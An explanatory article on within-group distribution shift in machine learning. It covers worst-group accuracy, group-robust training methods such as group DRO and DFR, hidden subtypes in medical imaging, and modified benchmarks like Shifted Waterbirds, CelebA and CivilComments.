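# Distribution shift within groups, and why group-robust methods can fail on it

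## Groups, spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. In many cases, the proportions of groups change, so that a kind of patient, bird or face that was rare in the training data is common where the model is used. Several training methods protect a model against such changes in proportion, but they assume that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. Within-group shift is a change in that distribution, and a model that copes well with new proportions can still fail when it occurs.

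### Training by the average

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ; a modern neural network has millions of them. A loss function ℓ turns each prediction into a penalty, which is near zero when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives a wrong label a high probability. Training is a search for parameters that make the penalties small. The ordinary way to do it, empirical risk minimisation or ERM, minimises the plain average over the n training examples:

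(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The goal is a low expected loss on future cases, and the average loss on the training sample serves as a proxy for it. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) explain in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that this proxy makes sense if future cases follow the same distribution as the training data. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the training set gets 1% of the weight in the average.

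ERM can learn any pattern that lowers the average training loss, even one that has little to do with the label. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates cows from camels by grass and sand, and so does badly on a cow in a desert. It also mentions networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on tokens particular hospitals left on their X-rays. Grass, sand and hospital tokens are spurious attributes, meaning properties that correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it.

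### Waterbirds

The standard test case is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs from a collection of 200 species and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbirds" and all other birds "landbirds". The water backgrounds were oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds were forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class had the matching background and the rest had the opposite one. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is the spurious attribute.

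Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, mainly so that the rare combinations would have enough images for a reliable measurement. The training counts below are from Jo and colleagues, and the test counts are from *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
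| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Total | 4,795 | | 5,794 | |

By these counts, waterbirds make up 23% of all training images but 85% (1,057 of 1,241) of those with a water background, so the background is a strong clue to the label. The clue is useless in the test set, where waterbirds make up 22% of all images and 22% of those with a water background. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a correlation between an attribute and a label spurious if, with the features that really belong to the label held fixed, knowing the label makes the attribute much more probable in the training data but no more probable in the test data.

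A rule that predicts "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Its accuracy on the test set would be 50%.

A trained network does better than this rule but still tends toward it. The training accuracy does not show the problem. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network classified 100% of the training images correctly in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of the test images in the worst group. A network of that size has enough capacity to fit 56 exceptions without learning a rule that works on new ones.

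### Groups and mixtures

A group is usually the set of examples that share a label y and an attribute a, written g = (y, a). Two types of bird and two backgrounds give the four groups in the table. In CelebA, the other common benchmark, the examples are celebrity portraits, the label is blond or non-blond hair, and the attribute is gender. Its smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images according to Sagawa and colleagues. Groups in which the usual link between attribute and label fails tend to be small, and researchers call them minority groups.

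With groups in hand one can write the training distribution P as a mixture:

P = Σ α_g P_g

Here P_g is the distribution of examples inside group g, and α_g is the proportion of group g in the data. The proportions are non-negative and sum to one. The formula describes picking a group g with probability α_g, then picking an example from P_g. For Waterbirds, the four values of α are the shares in the third column of the table. P_g for the last row is the distribution over all the pictures of waterbirds on land that the data-making process could have produced, and the training set holds 56 of them.

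Between-group shift is a change in α alone. The test distribution becomes Σ β_g P_g, with new proportions β and the same P_g. Yang and colleagues write the problem in this form, under the more common name of subpopulation shift. In Waterbirds, for example, images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and 11.1% of the test set, but the process that generates them is the same in both.

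Group proportions change for ordinary reasons. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a group consists of the patients who had the same combination of medical tests. The proportions α therefore reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination when the hospital collected the data, and clinical practice changes over time. The paper adds that a low average loss can hide poor results in a small group even if α stays constant.

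### Why the worst group

If nobody knows the future proportions β, it is hard to say which average to report. The usual answer is to report the lowest group accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write the worst-group accuracy of a classifier h as

WGA(h) = min over g of Pr[h(X) = Y], with (X, Y) drawn from P_g

In words: measure the accuracy on each group separately and keep the smallest figure.

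Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest accuracy a classifier can have on any mixture of the groups. On a test distribution with proportions β, the classifier's accuracy is the average of its group accuracies, each weighted by β_g. A weighted average can't fall below its smallest member, and it equals that member when the worst group has all the weight. The background-only rule, for example, has an accuracy of 95.0% at the training proportions, 50% at the test proportions and 0% when the test distribution contains only the worst group.

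Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on overall accuracy. A classifier that scores 90% on its worst group will score at least 90% overall, whatever the group proportions. This assumes that the accuracy on each group stays the same when β changes, which is true if P_g stays the same. If the pictures in the worst group change, the 90% applies only to the old pictures and no longer guarantees a minimum overall accuracy.

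For ERM on the original Waterbirds data, Jo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%. The average is only 2.3 points above that of a rule that uses nothing but the background. It stays high despite the low worst-group accuracy because it weights each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Suppose the worst group is the smallest one, waterbirds on land, which makes up 1.2% of the training set. An accuracy of 62.6% then means roughly 240 mistakes on 642 test images, but these lower the average by less than half a point. If the network got every waterbird on land wrong and did as well as before on everything else, the average would still be about 96.6%.

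Some papers compute the average differently. *DRoP* (2024), a paper on discarding training data, points out that the usual Waterbirds average weights groups by their skewed training proportions, and also reports the plain fraction of test images classified correctly. This choice affects comparisons between papers. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives ERM a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%, close to the figure above, but an average of only 90.7%, probably in part because it averages differently. Another advantage of worst-group accuracy is that it does not depend on how the groups are weighted.

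### What the network knows about the bird

A deep network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the output of the previous layer into a new list of numbers. The list passed to the last layer is the representation, a vector of features that summarises the image. For each label, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, write the classifier as W h(x), where h(x) is the representation and W is the table of weights in the last layer. The split is useful because a network can go wrong in either part. The representation may lack the information that distinguishes a gull from a crow, or it may contain that information but the last layer puts too much weight on background features.

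ERM's failure on Waterbirds seems to lie largely in the last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ERM networks on their own versions of the dataset, then tested them on normal images and on the same kind of birds against plain grey. The network trained with the usual 95% correlation went from 73.8% on its worst group to 93.7% when the background was removed. (The 73.8% is well above the 62.6% in Jo and colleagues' table, so ERM's score on this benchmark varies between studies.) A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% to 94%. These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, which no doubt helped. Still, they could plainly distinguish the birds, but the background had more influence on their predictions when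 the two conflicted.

### Three remedies and their common premise

Three methods recur in the experiments on within-group shift. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, trains a network to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, keeps the representation of an ERM network and retrains only the last layer on data in which the groups are equally common. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced LISA, which trains on blends of two examples that share a label but differ in attribute, or share an attribute but differ in label. This is meant to make the attribute useless for predicting the label.

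When used against between-group shift, all three methods assume that P_g is the same in training and test. This assumption is built into Group DRO's objective, which covers exactly those test distributions that are mixtures of the training groups. Yao and colleagues include it in their problem definition: training and test share the same group distributions and differ only in the mixture weights. The assumption is less explicit in DFR, but a last layer fitted to a group-balanced sample will suit the test data only to the extent that the sample resembles them. The assumption remains standard. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues described subpopulation shift as a setting in which the group proportions may change while the distribution within each group stays fixed.

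Jo and colleagues object that the premise is weakest for minority groups, where the methods depend on it most. Such a group has few training examples by definition, and a small sample can easily miss part of what the group contains. The dataset's waterbirds include albatrosses, pelicans, puffins, gulls, terns, mallards and grebes, and 56 pictures have to represent all of them on land.

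## What it means for a group to change inside

Under within-group shift, the training distribution is still the mixture Σ α_g P_g, but the test distribution is

Σ β_g Q_g

where Q_g is the distribution of examples inside group g at test, and Q_g differs from P_g for at least one group. Jo and colleagues write the problem in this form. Pure between-group shift is the special case in which Q_g = P_g for every group.

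Suppose a group contains two subtypes that the group labels do not record. Subtype A makes up 90% of the group in training, and the classifier gets 5% of it wrong. Subtype B makes up the other 10%, and the classifier gets 60% of it wrong. The error on the whole group is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. If only subtype B appears at test, the group's error rises to 60%, even though the classifier is the same and the group may be no more common than before. In general, the error is 5% plus 55 percentage points times the share of B, so an even split gives 32.5%.

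If this was the worst group, its accuracy of 89.5% would have looked like a lower bound on overall accuracy, but overall accuracy can fall below it when the mix of A and B changes. Within-group shift would be harmless if the classifier had the same error rate on A and B, because changing their mix would not affect its accuracy. The loss of accuracy depends on how much the group changes and how unevenly errors are distributed within it.

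### Splitting the change in loss

Write R(P_g) for the classifier's expected loss on new examples from P_g, and R(Q_g) for its expected loss on examples from Q_g. Adding and subtracting Σ β_g R(P_g) splits the change in overall loss into two parts:

Σ β_g R(Q_g) − Σ α_g R(P_g) = Σ (β_g − α_g) R(P_g) + Σ β_g [R(Q_g) − R(P_g)]

The first sum on the right is the effect of changing the group proportions while holding the groups themselves fixed. The second is the effect of changes inside the groups, weighted by how common each group is at test time.

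If the group from the example makes up 5% of the training distribution and the classifier's error on everything else is 2%, its overall error is 2.4%. If half of the test examples come from this group, and all of the group's test examples are subtype B, the overall error rises by 28.6 points to 31%. By the formula, 3.8 points of that rise come from the new proportions and 24.8 from the change inside the group.

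The split depends on the order of the two changes, however. If the group changes inside while it is still 5% of the data, the overall error rises by only 2.5 points, and the new proportions then add 26.1. Most of the increase occurs only when both changes are present. Within-group shift in a minority group is easy to miss partly because the shift barely affects the average error while the group is rare.

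Measuring accuracy separately for each group avoids the ambiguity, because a drop in a group's accuracy beyond sampling noise must come from a change inside that group.

### Groups with and without the label

In Waterbirds and CelebA, the label is part of what defines a group. Everyone in the group "blond men" is blond, so the labels inside the group cannot change, but the inputs can. For example, the men may be older or the photographs darker. Jo and colleagues express this mathematically by setting the distance between two examples with different labels to infinity.

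Other work defines groups without the label. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) give hospitals, geographic regions and demographic groups as examples in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. A hospital's patients include both sick and healthy people, so more can change inside such a group. The disease may become more common, which changes the label rate. The relation between input and label may also change, so that the same recorded symptoms go with a different risk of disease.

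A change in the relation between input and label is harder to handle, because a classifier that is right about the old relation may have to be wrong about the new one. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how often this happens in tabular data about people and traffic. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and split each loss of accuracy into the part due to a change in the inputs and the part due to a change in the relation. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test data, and the changed relation accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of them (the paper's introduction gives 80%). For example, a model that predicted income from census data lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and the changed relation accounted for 89% of that loss.

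By contrast, models that Liu and colleagues trained on the largest standard demographic group in a dataset, such as white men, did nearly as well on the smallest, such as non-white women, as models fitted to that smaller group. This suggests that the relation between input and label was much the same in both groups. Demographic labels alone would therefore have been little help in identifying the changes that hurt performance elsewhere.

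Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the result for tables. A census row leaves out much of what determines a person's income, and the missing factors differ from place to place. A photograph of a bird, however, usually contains enough to identify it. This makes the image benchmarks comparatively favourable, because one classifier could in principle be right both before and after the shift. Good results on them are evidence about changes in the inputs, but not about changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

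### How a group comes to differ from its training sample

In the simplest case, known subtypes change in frequency. For example, a "flu" label covers influenza types A, B and C, and the mix can differ between the year a hospital collected its data and the year it uses the classifier. All the types are in the training data, but in the wrong proportions.

A group may also gain a new subtype that is absent from the training data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that new treatments leave new visual traces in medical images. For example, if surgeons adopt a new implant, X-rays of patients who have it join an existing group.

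Finally, the group may be stable but the training sample may represent it poorly. Q_g equals P_g in this case, so strictly nothing has shifted. But a training method uses only a sample from P_g, and the difference between the sample and the group has much the same effect as a shift. Konti and colleagues list finite samples as a cause of within-group uncertainty, along with drift over time and changes in the population.

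This last problem is worst for minority groups. Suppose that 2% of all possible pictures of waterbirds on land show one particular kind of bird. A random sample of 56 pictures, the number in the Waterbirds training set, has a 0.98⁵⁶ chance of missing that kind, or about 32%. For a kind that makes up 2% of landbirds on land, which have 3,498 training pictures, the chance is practically zero. More common subtypes are affected too. If a subtype's true share is 10%, its share of the sample is typically off by 4 percentage points in the small group and half a point in the large one, and on average only five or six of the 56 pictures show it.

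If a robust training method gives all four Waterbirds groups equal weight, each picture of a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a picture of a landbird on land. The method is meant to do this, but it also gives a quarter of the total weight to a very small sample, so that sample's accidental features have more influence on the model.

### Hidden subtypes in medical images

The best-known measurements of how unevenly errors fall inside real groups come from medical imaging. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the problem hidden stratification, in which a class contains unlabelled subsets and a good overall score hides poor results on some of them.

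One striking case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall.

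Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly describes patients already in treatment. A hospital using the classifier to detect untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones, would be applying it to the subtype on which it does worst. The share of the pneumothorax group with drains would fall from 80% to almost zero.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, found a similar pattern in photographs of skin lesions. A brightly coloured patch appeared in 48% of the benign images and made those images easy to tell from malignant ones. The AUC fell when the researchers excluded those images, and fell further when they kept only the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy.

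| Task | Measure | All cases | Hardest subtype reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 (no chest drain) | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |
| Abnormal bone or joint X-ray | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 (degenerative disease) | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 0.900 (subtle fractures) | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |
| Malignant skin lesion | AUC | 0.957 | 0.875 (lesions that needed a biopsy) | Sohoni and colleagues |

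Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier detects. The strength of these results varies. The figure for subtle hip fractures comes from only 38 cases, so it represents about four missed fractures. The figure for degenerative joint disease partly reflects bad labels, because the original annotators had marked only 60% of such images as abnormal, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that it matters clinically. The pneumothorax result is the most worrying of the four. The studies measured uneven performance that would make it risky to move a classifier to a new population, but none of them tested such a move.

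Recorded patient data don't necessarily reveal these subtypes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that clinically relevant failures often do not correspond to the metadata available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that a fairness audit comparing patients by recorded attributes cannot detect a problem that comes from the image signal itself if no clinical log mentions it.

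### Would finer groups be enough?

One could object that all within-group shift is between-group shift with labels that are too coarse. If we split the pneumothorax group by whether the patient has a chest drain, the change inside one group becomes a change in the proportions of two. In general, if group g is a mixture of subtypes and only their frequencies change, the subtypes can serve as the groups, and the usual assumption holds again. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* uses this idea, assuming that each class consists of unknown subclasses and that the data change only because the frequencies of these subclasses change.

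The objection is right for subtypes that are labelled and well represented in training. In the 90/10 example, treating A and B as separate groups would show that worst-group accuracy is 40%, and Group DRO could then target B directly. Sohoni and colleagues report that on CelebA, ordinary training on the labels "blond" and "not blond" reached 40.3% accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender, while Group DRO with those combinations as its groups reached 89.3%.

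Coarse groups can make matters worse. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which the label and a spurious attribute are each 0 or 1. In the first group, examples with attribute 1 always have label 1, while those with attribute 0 have either label equally often. In the second group, examples with attribute 0 always have label 0, while those with attribute 1 have either label. To break the link between attribute 1 and label 1, training needs more weight on examples with attribute 1 and label 0, which occur only in the second group. But Group DRO weights each group as a unit, so it also puts more weight on the examples that link attribute 0 to label 0. No weighting of the two groups removes both links. Weighting four groups, one for each combination of attribute and label, would easily remove them.

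Dividing the data into finer groups does not help if the training set has no examples of a new group. In MetaShift, a benchmark of cats and dogs in different surroundings, the training cats are on beds and sofas and the training dogs are with benches and bikes, while all 460 test images show cats or dogs on shelves, by Luo and colleagues' counts. One can define the groups "cat on shelf" and "dog on shelf", but the training set has no images of either to reweight. Jo and colleagues make the same point about robust methods that work by reweighting, which can only cover test distributions that are new weightings of the training samples.

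A subtype can also be hard to classify for reasons other than rarity. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish imbalance, which group labels can correct, from inherent hardness, where a subtype looks too much like another class. Their skin-lesion results fit inherent hardness. Even with the true subtype labels, Group DRO had an AUC of 0.875 on lesions that had needed a biopsy, the same as ordinary training.

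Splitting a small group into subtypes also leaves few examples of each for training and evaluation. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as glasses, beard or hat, would divide the blond men in CelebA into 1,024 subtypes. The training set has 1,387 blond men, so the average subtype would have between one and two pictures. The Waterbirds validation set, which researchers use to choose between models, has 133 waterbirds on land. A subtype that makes up a tenth of them has about 13 pictures, so a measured error of 60% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

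Somebody also has to know which subtypes to label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that a list of subtypes is limited by its author's understanding, and that new pathologies can make it obsolete. Sohoni and colleagues looked for subtypes automatically instead. They trained an ordinary network, clustered the examples of each class by their representations, and used the clusters as groups for Group DRO. Without any subtype labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. True labels gave 89.3% on CelebA, and the clusters probably fell well short of that because they were impure. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were blond men.

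Researchers disagree somewhat about how well clustering can find subtypes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* calls it paradoxical to search a network's representation for nuisance properties, since training pushes the network to ignore them. Sohoni and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that the prediction depends only on the representation, so two subtypes with identical representations would have identical error rates. If the network does worse on one subtype, the representations must differ, and a larger gap in accuracy implies a larger difference. This argument seems right, but a clustering program may still fail to find the difference. Nor can it find subtypes that are missing from the data, such as patients with an implant that did not exist when the hospital took the X-rays.

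### Where the fixed-group assumption came from

The idea that proportions change while each component stays the same is older than Group DRO. In its simplest version, the components are the classes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) showed how to correct a trained classifier when classes are more or less common in the real world than in the training set.

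The general version of the fixed-group assumption seems to go back to 2006, when Storkey and Sugiyama defined latent prior probability change in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*. Each example has a hidden source r. The distribution of inputs and labels given r is the same in training and test, and only the frequency of each r changes. The fixed-group assumption is the case where r is the group. Storkey and Sugiyama thought latent prior probability change could arguably cover most cases, because r can include any known structure of the problem. The finer-groups objection is much the same idea. Researchers also saw early on that classes could change inside as well as in frequency. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro named both kinds of change in the title of their 2009 paper, *Improving Classification under Changes in Class and Within-Class Distributions*.

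*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) brought the assumption into robust training for a technical reason. Earlier methods minimised the loss under the worst reweighting of individual training examples, within some limit on the total change. This amounts to making every example its own group, and Hu and colleagues proved that it achieves little in classification. When the loss counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, the worst reweighting moves weight onto the misclassified examples, and the resulting error depends only on how common those examples were. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error is therefore also the best in the worst case.

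Their solution was to let the weights vary only between groups. On Adult, a census dataset, they grouped the examples by class and measured the error under the worst reweighting of the groups. This worst-case error was 30.4% for both ordinary training and the method that reweighted single examples, and 19.1% for the group-based method. However, the group-based method raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

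Hu and colleagues introduced the fixed-group assumption to robust training as a restriction that made the problem useful to solve, not as a finding about data. They left the choice of groups to the user, who should know which shifts to expect, and suggested grouping examples by class, by subtype, or by the time and place of collection. They reasoned that examples collected together are likely to "share the same destiny" later.

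## Test sets built to contain within-group shift

Researchers cannot use the usual versions of Waterbirds and CelebA to test what happens when the fixed-group assumption fails, because the training and test examples in each group come from the same source. They have therefore altered existing datasets so that the distribution within at least one group changes between training and test. Jo and colleagues made three such sets, from coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues adapted the digits and CelebA sets and added one of online comments. Konti and colleagues changed the mix of education levels in census data.

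The counts below for digits, CelebA and comments are from Shen and colleagues.

| Set | Group that changes | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted CMNIST | Red digits with label 1 | 3,091, upright | 2,431, upright in Jo and colleagues' version, rotated in Shen and colleagues' | 8,953, rotated by 90° |
| Shifted Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | Waterfowl only | Not specified | Seabirds only |
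| Shifted CelebA | Blond men | 1,461, none with glasses | 172, none with glasses | 116, all with glasses |
| Shifted CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention black people | 2,738, none also mentioning white people | 533, unchanged | 1,910, all also mentioning white people |
| Adult, education shift | All six groups | Equal shares of each education level | Not specified | Natural mix, or mixes from 90–10 to 10–90 |

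The first four sets each change one group and leave the others unchanged, but they differ considerably in what a classifier must do to perform well on them. None of the papers analyses these differences in detail, so the comparisons below are mostly inferences from how the sets are built.

### Rotated digits

CMNIST is a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits. The classifier has to label digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, and the spurious attribute is colour. In the 30,000 training images, about 80% of those with label 0 are red and about 80% of those with label 1 are green. In the 20,000 test images, about 90% of those with label 0 are green and about 90% of those with label 1 are red. Red digits with label 1 go from 10% of the training set to 45% of the test set. In the shifted version, the test images in this group are also turned on their side, so both the group's frequency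 and the images in it change.

Jo and colleagues follow the dataset's original design and deliberately flip each label with a probability of 25%, so about a quarter of the images with label 1 show a digit from 0 to 4. The image gives no indication of which labels were flipped, so a classifier that recognised every digit perfectly would be right on only about 75% of each group.

No other rule can raise the worst-group accuracy above about 75%, apart from chance variation in the sample, so a score of 72% is close to the best possible. For example, on the green images, none of which are rotated, a perfect digit reader that answered "1" for some digits from 0 to 4 would gain on the images with label 1 but lose three times as much on those with label 0.

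The noise also makes colour a better clue than shape during training, since colour alone gives the right label 80% of the time and shape alone only 75%. If the colours follow the flipped labels, as in the original design, about 57% of the red digits from 5 to 9 in the training set have label 0. The most accurate rule on the training distribution would then ignore shape, which helps explain why ERM does very badly on this dataset even without rotation.

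The rotation adds a transformation that no group had in training. The green digits are all upright too, so a network can't learn from them what a sideways 7 looks like, and reweighting the training images can't supply one. The network has to rely on features that still identify a digit after a quarter turn, perhaps from its pretraining on ordinary photographs. The rotation is not a misleading clue, though, because nothing in the training set links it to the wrong label.

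Jo and colleagues rotated only the test images. Shen and colleagues object that this makes the validation set too different from the test set to be of much use for tuning, and they attribute variations of 8 to 10 percentage points between random seeds to this mismatch. They therefore also rotated the validation images of the same group. This makes the results steadier but changes the problem, because the developer now has examples of the shift before the test.

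Because every rotated image in the new validation set has label 1, a method that fits parameters to validation data, as Shen and colleagues' methods do, could learn that a sideways digit means label 1. The green groups would still limit worst-group accuracy to about 75%, but the rotated group would become easier to classify for a reason unrelated to reading digits.

### Familiar birds on a new background

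Jo and colleagues built Shifted Waterbirds so that the training pictures of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl, such as mallards, grebes and mergansers. The test pictures in that group show only seabirds, including albatrosses, cormorants, gulls, pelicans, puffins and terns. They also corrected the labels of three landbird species.

Seabirds are missing from only one part of the training data. They still appear in the group of waterbirds on water, and thousands of other training pictures have land backgrounds. A network that has learned to recognise gulls over the sea now has to recognise them in front of trees. Recognising a new combination of familiar birds and backgrounds should be easier than handling a transformation the network has never seen.

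What the network has learned about gulls also remains correct, because every gull in the training set is a waterbird. But the network may have learned gull features poorly, because gulls in training always appear with water, and the water alone would usually be enough to get the label right. Jo and colleagues describe the shift in species as moderate.

The size of the training group may also matter. The original test set has far more waterbirds on land than the training set, so if Jo and colleagues moved the test set's waterfowl into the training set, the training group could have grown despite losing its seabirds. This is a guess based on how the CelebA set was made, but it would be one reason for the shift to do less damage than its description suggests.

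### Glasses and double mentions as new shortcuts

The CelebA set looks like another case of a missing subtype. None of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, and all of those in the test set do. Shen and colleagues, who say they followed Jo and colleagues' procedure, moved 164 blond men without glasses from test to training. They moved 90 with glasses from training to test, and another 10 from validation to test. The number of blond men in the training set rose from 1,387 to 1,461, so the shift doesn't depend on making them rarer.

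These moves imply that 116 of the dataset's 1,749 blond men (6.6%) wear glasses. All 116 are now in the test set, which originally had only 16 of them.

In the training set, glasses are removed only from blond men. Non-blond men still wear them, so for men, glasses perfectly predict the label "not blond". At test, this prediction is wrong for the entire group of blond men. The Waterbirds shift only removes some of the network's evidence for the right answer, while this shift also adds evidence for the wrong one.

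Balancing the groups makes the new clue stronger. If non-blond men wear glasses as often as blond men did in the original training set, about 6.5%, there would be roughly 4,300 non-blond men with glasses. At the natural training proportions, 97.7% of men without glasses are non-blond, compared with 100% of men with glasses, so glasses add very little information about hair color.

A group-balanced method gives blond and non-blond men equal total weight. Non-blond men then account for 48% of the weight on men without glasses, but still 100% of the weight on men with glasses. Balancing therefore removes gender as a clue to hair colour but makes glasses a strong one. In the original dataset, under the same assumption, glasses would not have helped the network predict a man's hair colour after balancing.

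*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) raises the general concern that mitigating one shortcut may amplify others. It points out that most work on the subject assumes a single shortcut, although real images contain several. The group labels in CelebA record gender but not glasses, so a method that uses these labels has no direct information about the second shortcut.

Some caution is needed here because blond women with glasses remain in the training set, so glasses don't perfectly predict non-blond hair across both sexes. The network has to combine glasses with the person's sex to get a perfect rule, and only experiments can show how far it does so. Jo and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, using heat maps of the image regions that influence a prediction. For several blond men with glasses, the Group DRO network's maps highlighted the face or the glasses instead of the hair. But Jo and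 colleagues chose these pictures from the ones that Group DRO got wrong and their own method got right, so the maps don't show how common the pattern is.

Blond men with glasses may also have been harder to classify from the start. The original test set has too few of them to tell. Only 16 of its 180 blond men wear glasses, and a classifier that got all 16 wrong could still reach 91% on the group. A drop in accuracy from the original test to the shifted one could therefore reflect both the removal of glasses from training and a difficulty that was already there. One could separate the two by leaving some blond men with glasses in the training set and testing on the rest.

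Shifted CivilComments has the same structure. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, with annotations for the identities they mention. Within the group of toxic comments that mention black people, Shen and colleagues moved the 1,278 training comments that also mention white people to the test set, and moved 905 test comments that don't mention white people to the training set.

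Only toxic comments moved, while non-toxic comments that mention both identities stayed in the training set, so no training comment that mentions both is toxic. At test, every comment in the changed group mentions both and is toxic. Mentioning both identities corresponds to the glasses. Toxic comments that mention white but not black people correspond to the blond women with glasses, since they stop "white" from being a reliable sign of non-toxicity by itself.

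The new clue is probably strong even without balancing. About 31% of the original training comments that mention black people are toxic. Suppose the non-toxic ones mention white people as often as the toxic ones did before the shift, 41% of the time. After the shift, about 41% of the comments that mention only black people are toxic, and none of those that mention both are. If toxic and non-toxic comments have equal weight, the toxic share rises to 63% for comments that mention only black people and stays at zero for those that mention both.

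This is a better test than CelebA in two respects. The missing subtype was a large part of the original group, and the test group has 1,910 examples, compared with CelebA's 116. It also shows that one can build such a set from text. Jo and colleagues had left text for future work because subtype labels are hard to obtain for it, but the identity annotations in CivilComments supplied them.

The validation sets, however, differ in how much of the test subtype they contain. Shen and colleagues left the 533 validation comments in the changed group as they were. Double mentions appeared in 41% of this group in both the original training and test sets, so they probably appear in about 220 of the validation comments. A developer can use these comments to choose a model that handles the test subtype. In Shen and colleagues' digits set, the whole validation group is rotated, but the CelebA validation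 set has no blond men with glasses. A method that relies heavily on validation data therefore has an advantage on the digits and comments that it lacks on CelebA.

### A change of mix in census data

Konti and colleagues used the Adult census data, which cover 47,621 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They combined three racial categories with the two income labels to get six groups.

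| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White, $50,000 or less | 30,301 | 64% |
| White, over $50,000 | 10,485 | 22% |
| Black, $50,000 or less | 3,980 | 8% |
| Other race, $50,000 or less | 1,799 | 4% |
| Black, over $50,000 | 555 | 1% |
| Other race, over $50,000 | 501 | 1% |

Their training sets contained every level of education equally often, while the first test set kept the natural mix. They repeated the experiment with ten random splits. In a second experiment, they divided people at half a standard deviation above the mean on the education scale and built test sets with between 10% and 90% of people above that cutoff.

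All levels of education are present in training and only their frequencies change, making this the mildest kind of within-group shift. This test set is the only one of the five with intermediate steps, so it can show whether accuracy falls gradually as the mix of education levels moves away from the training data.

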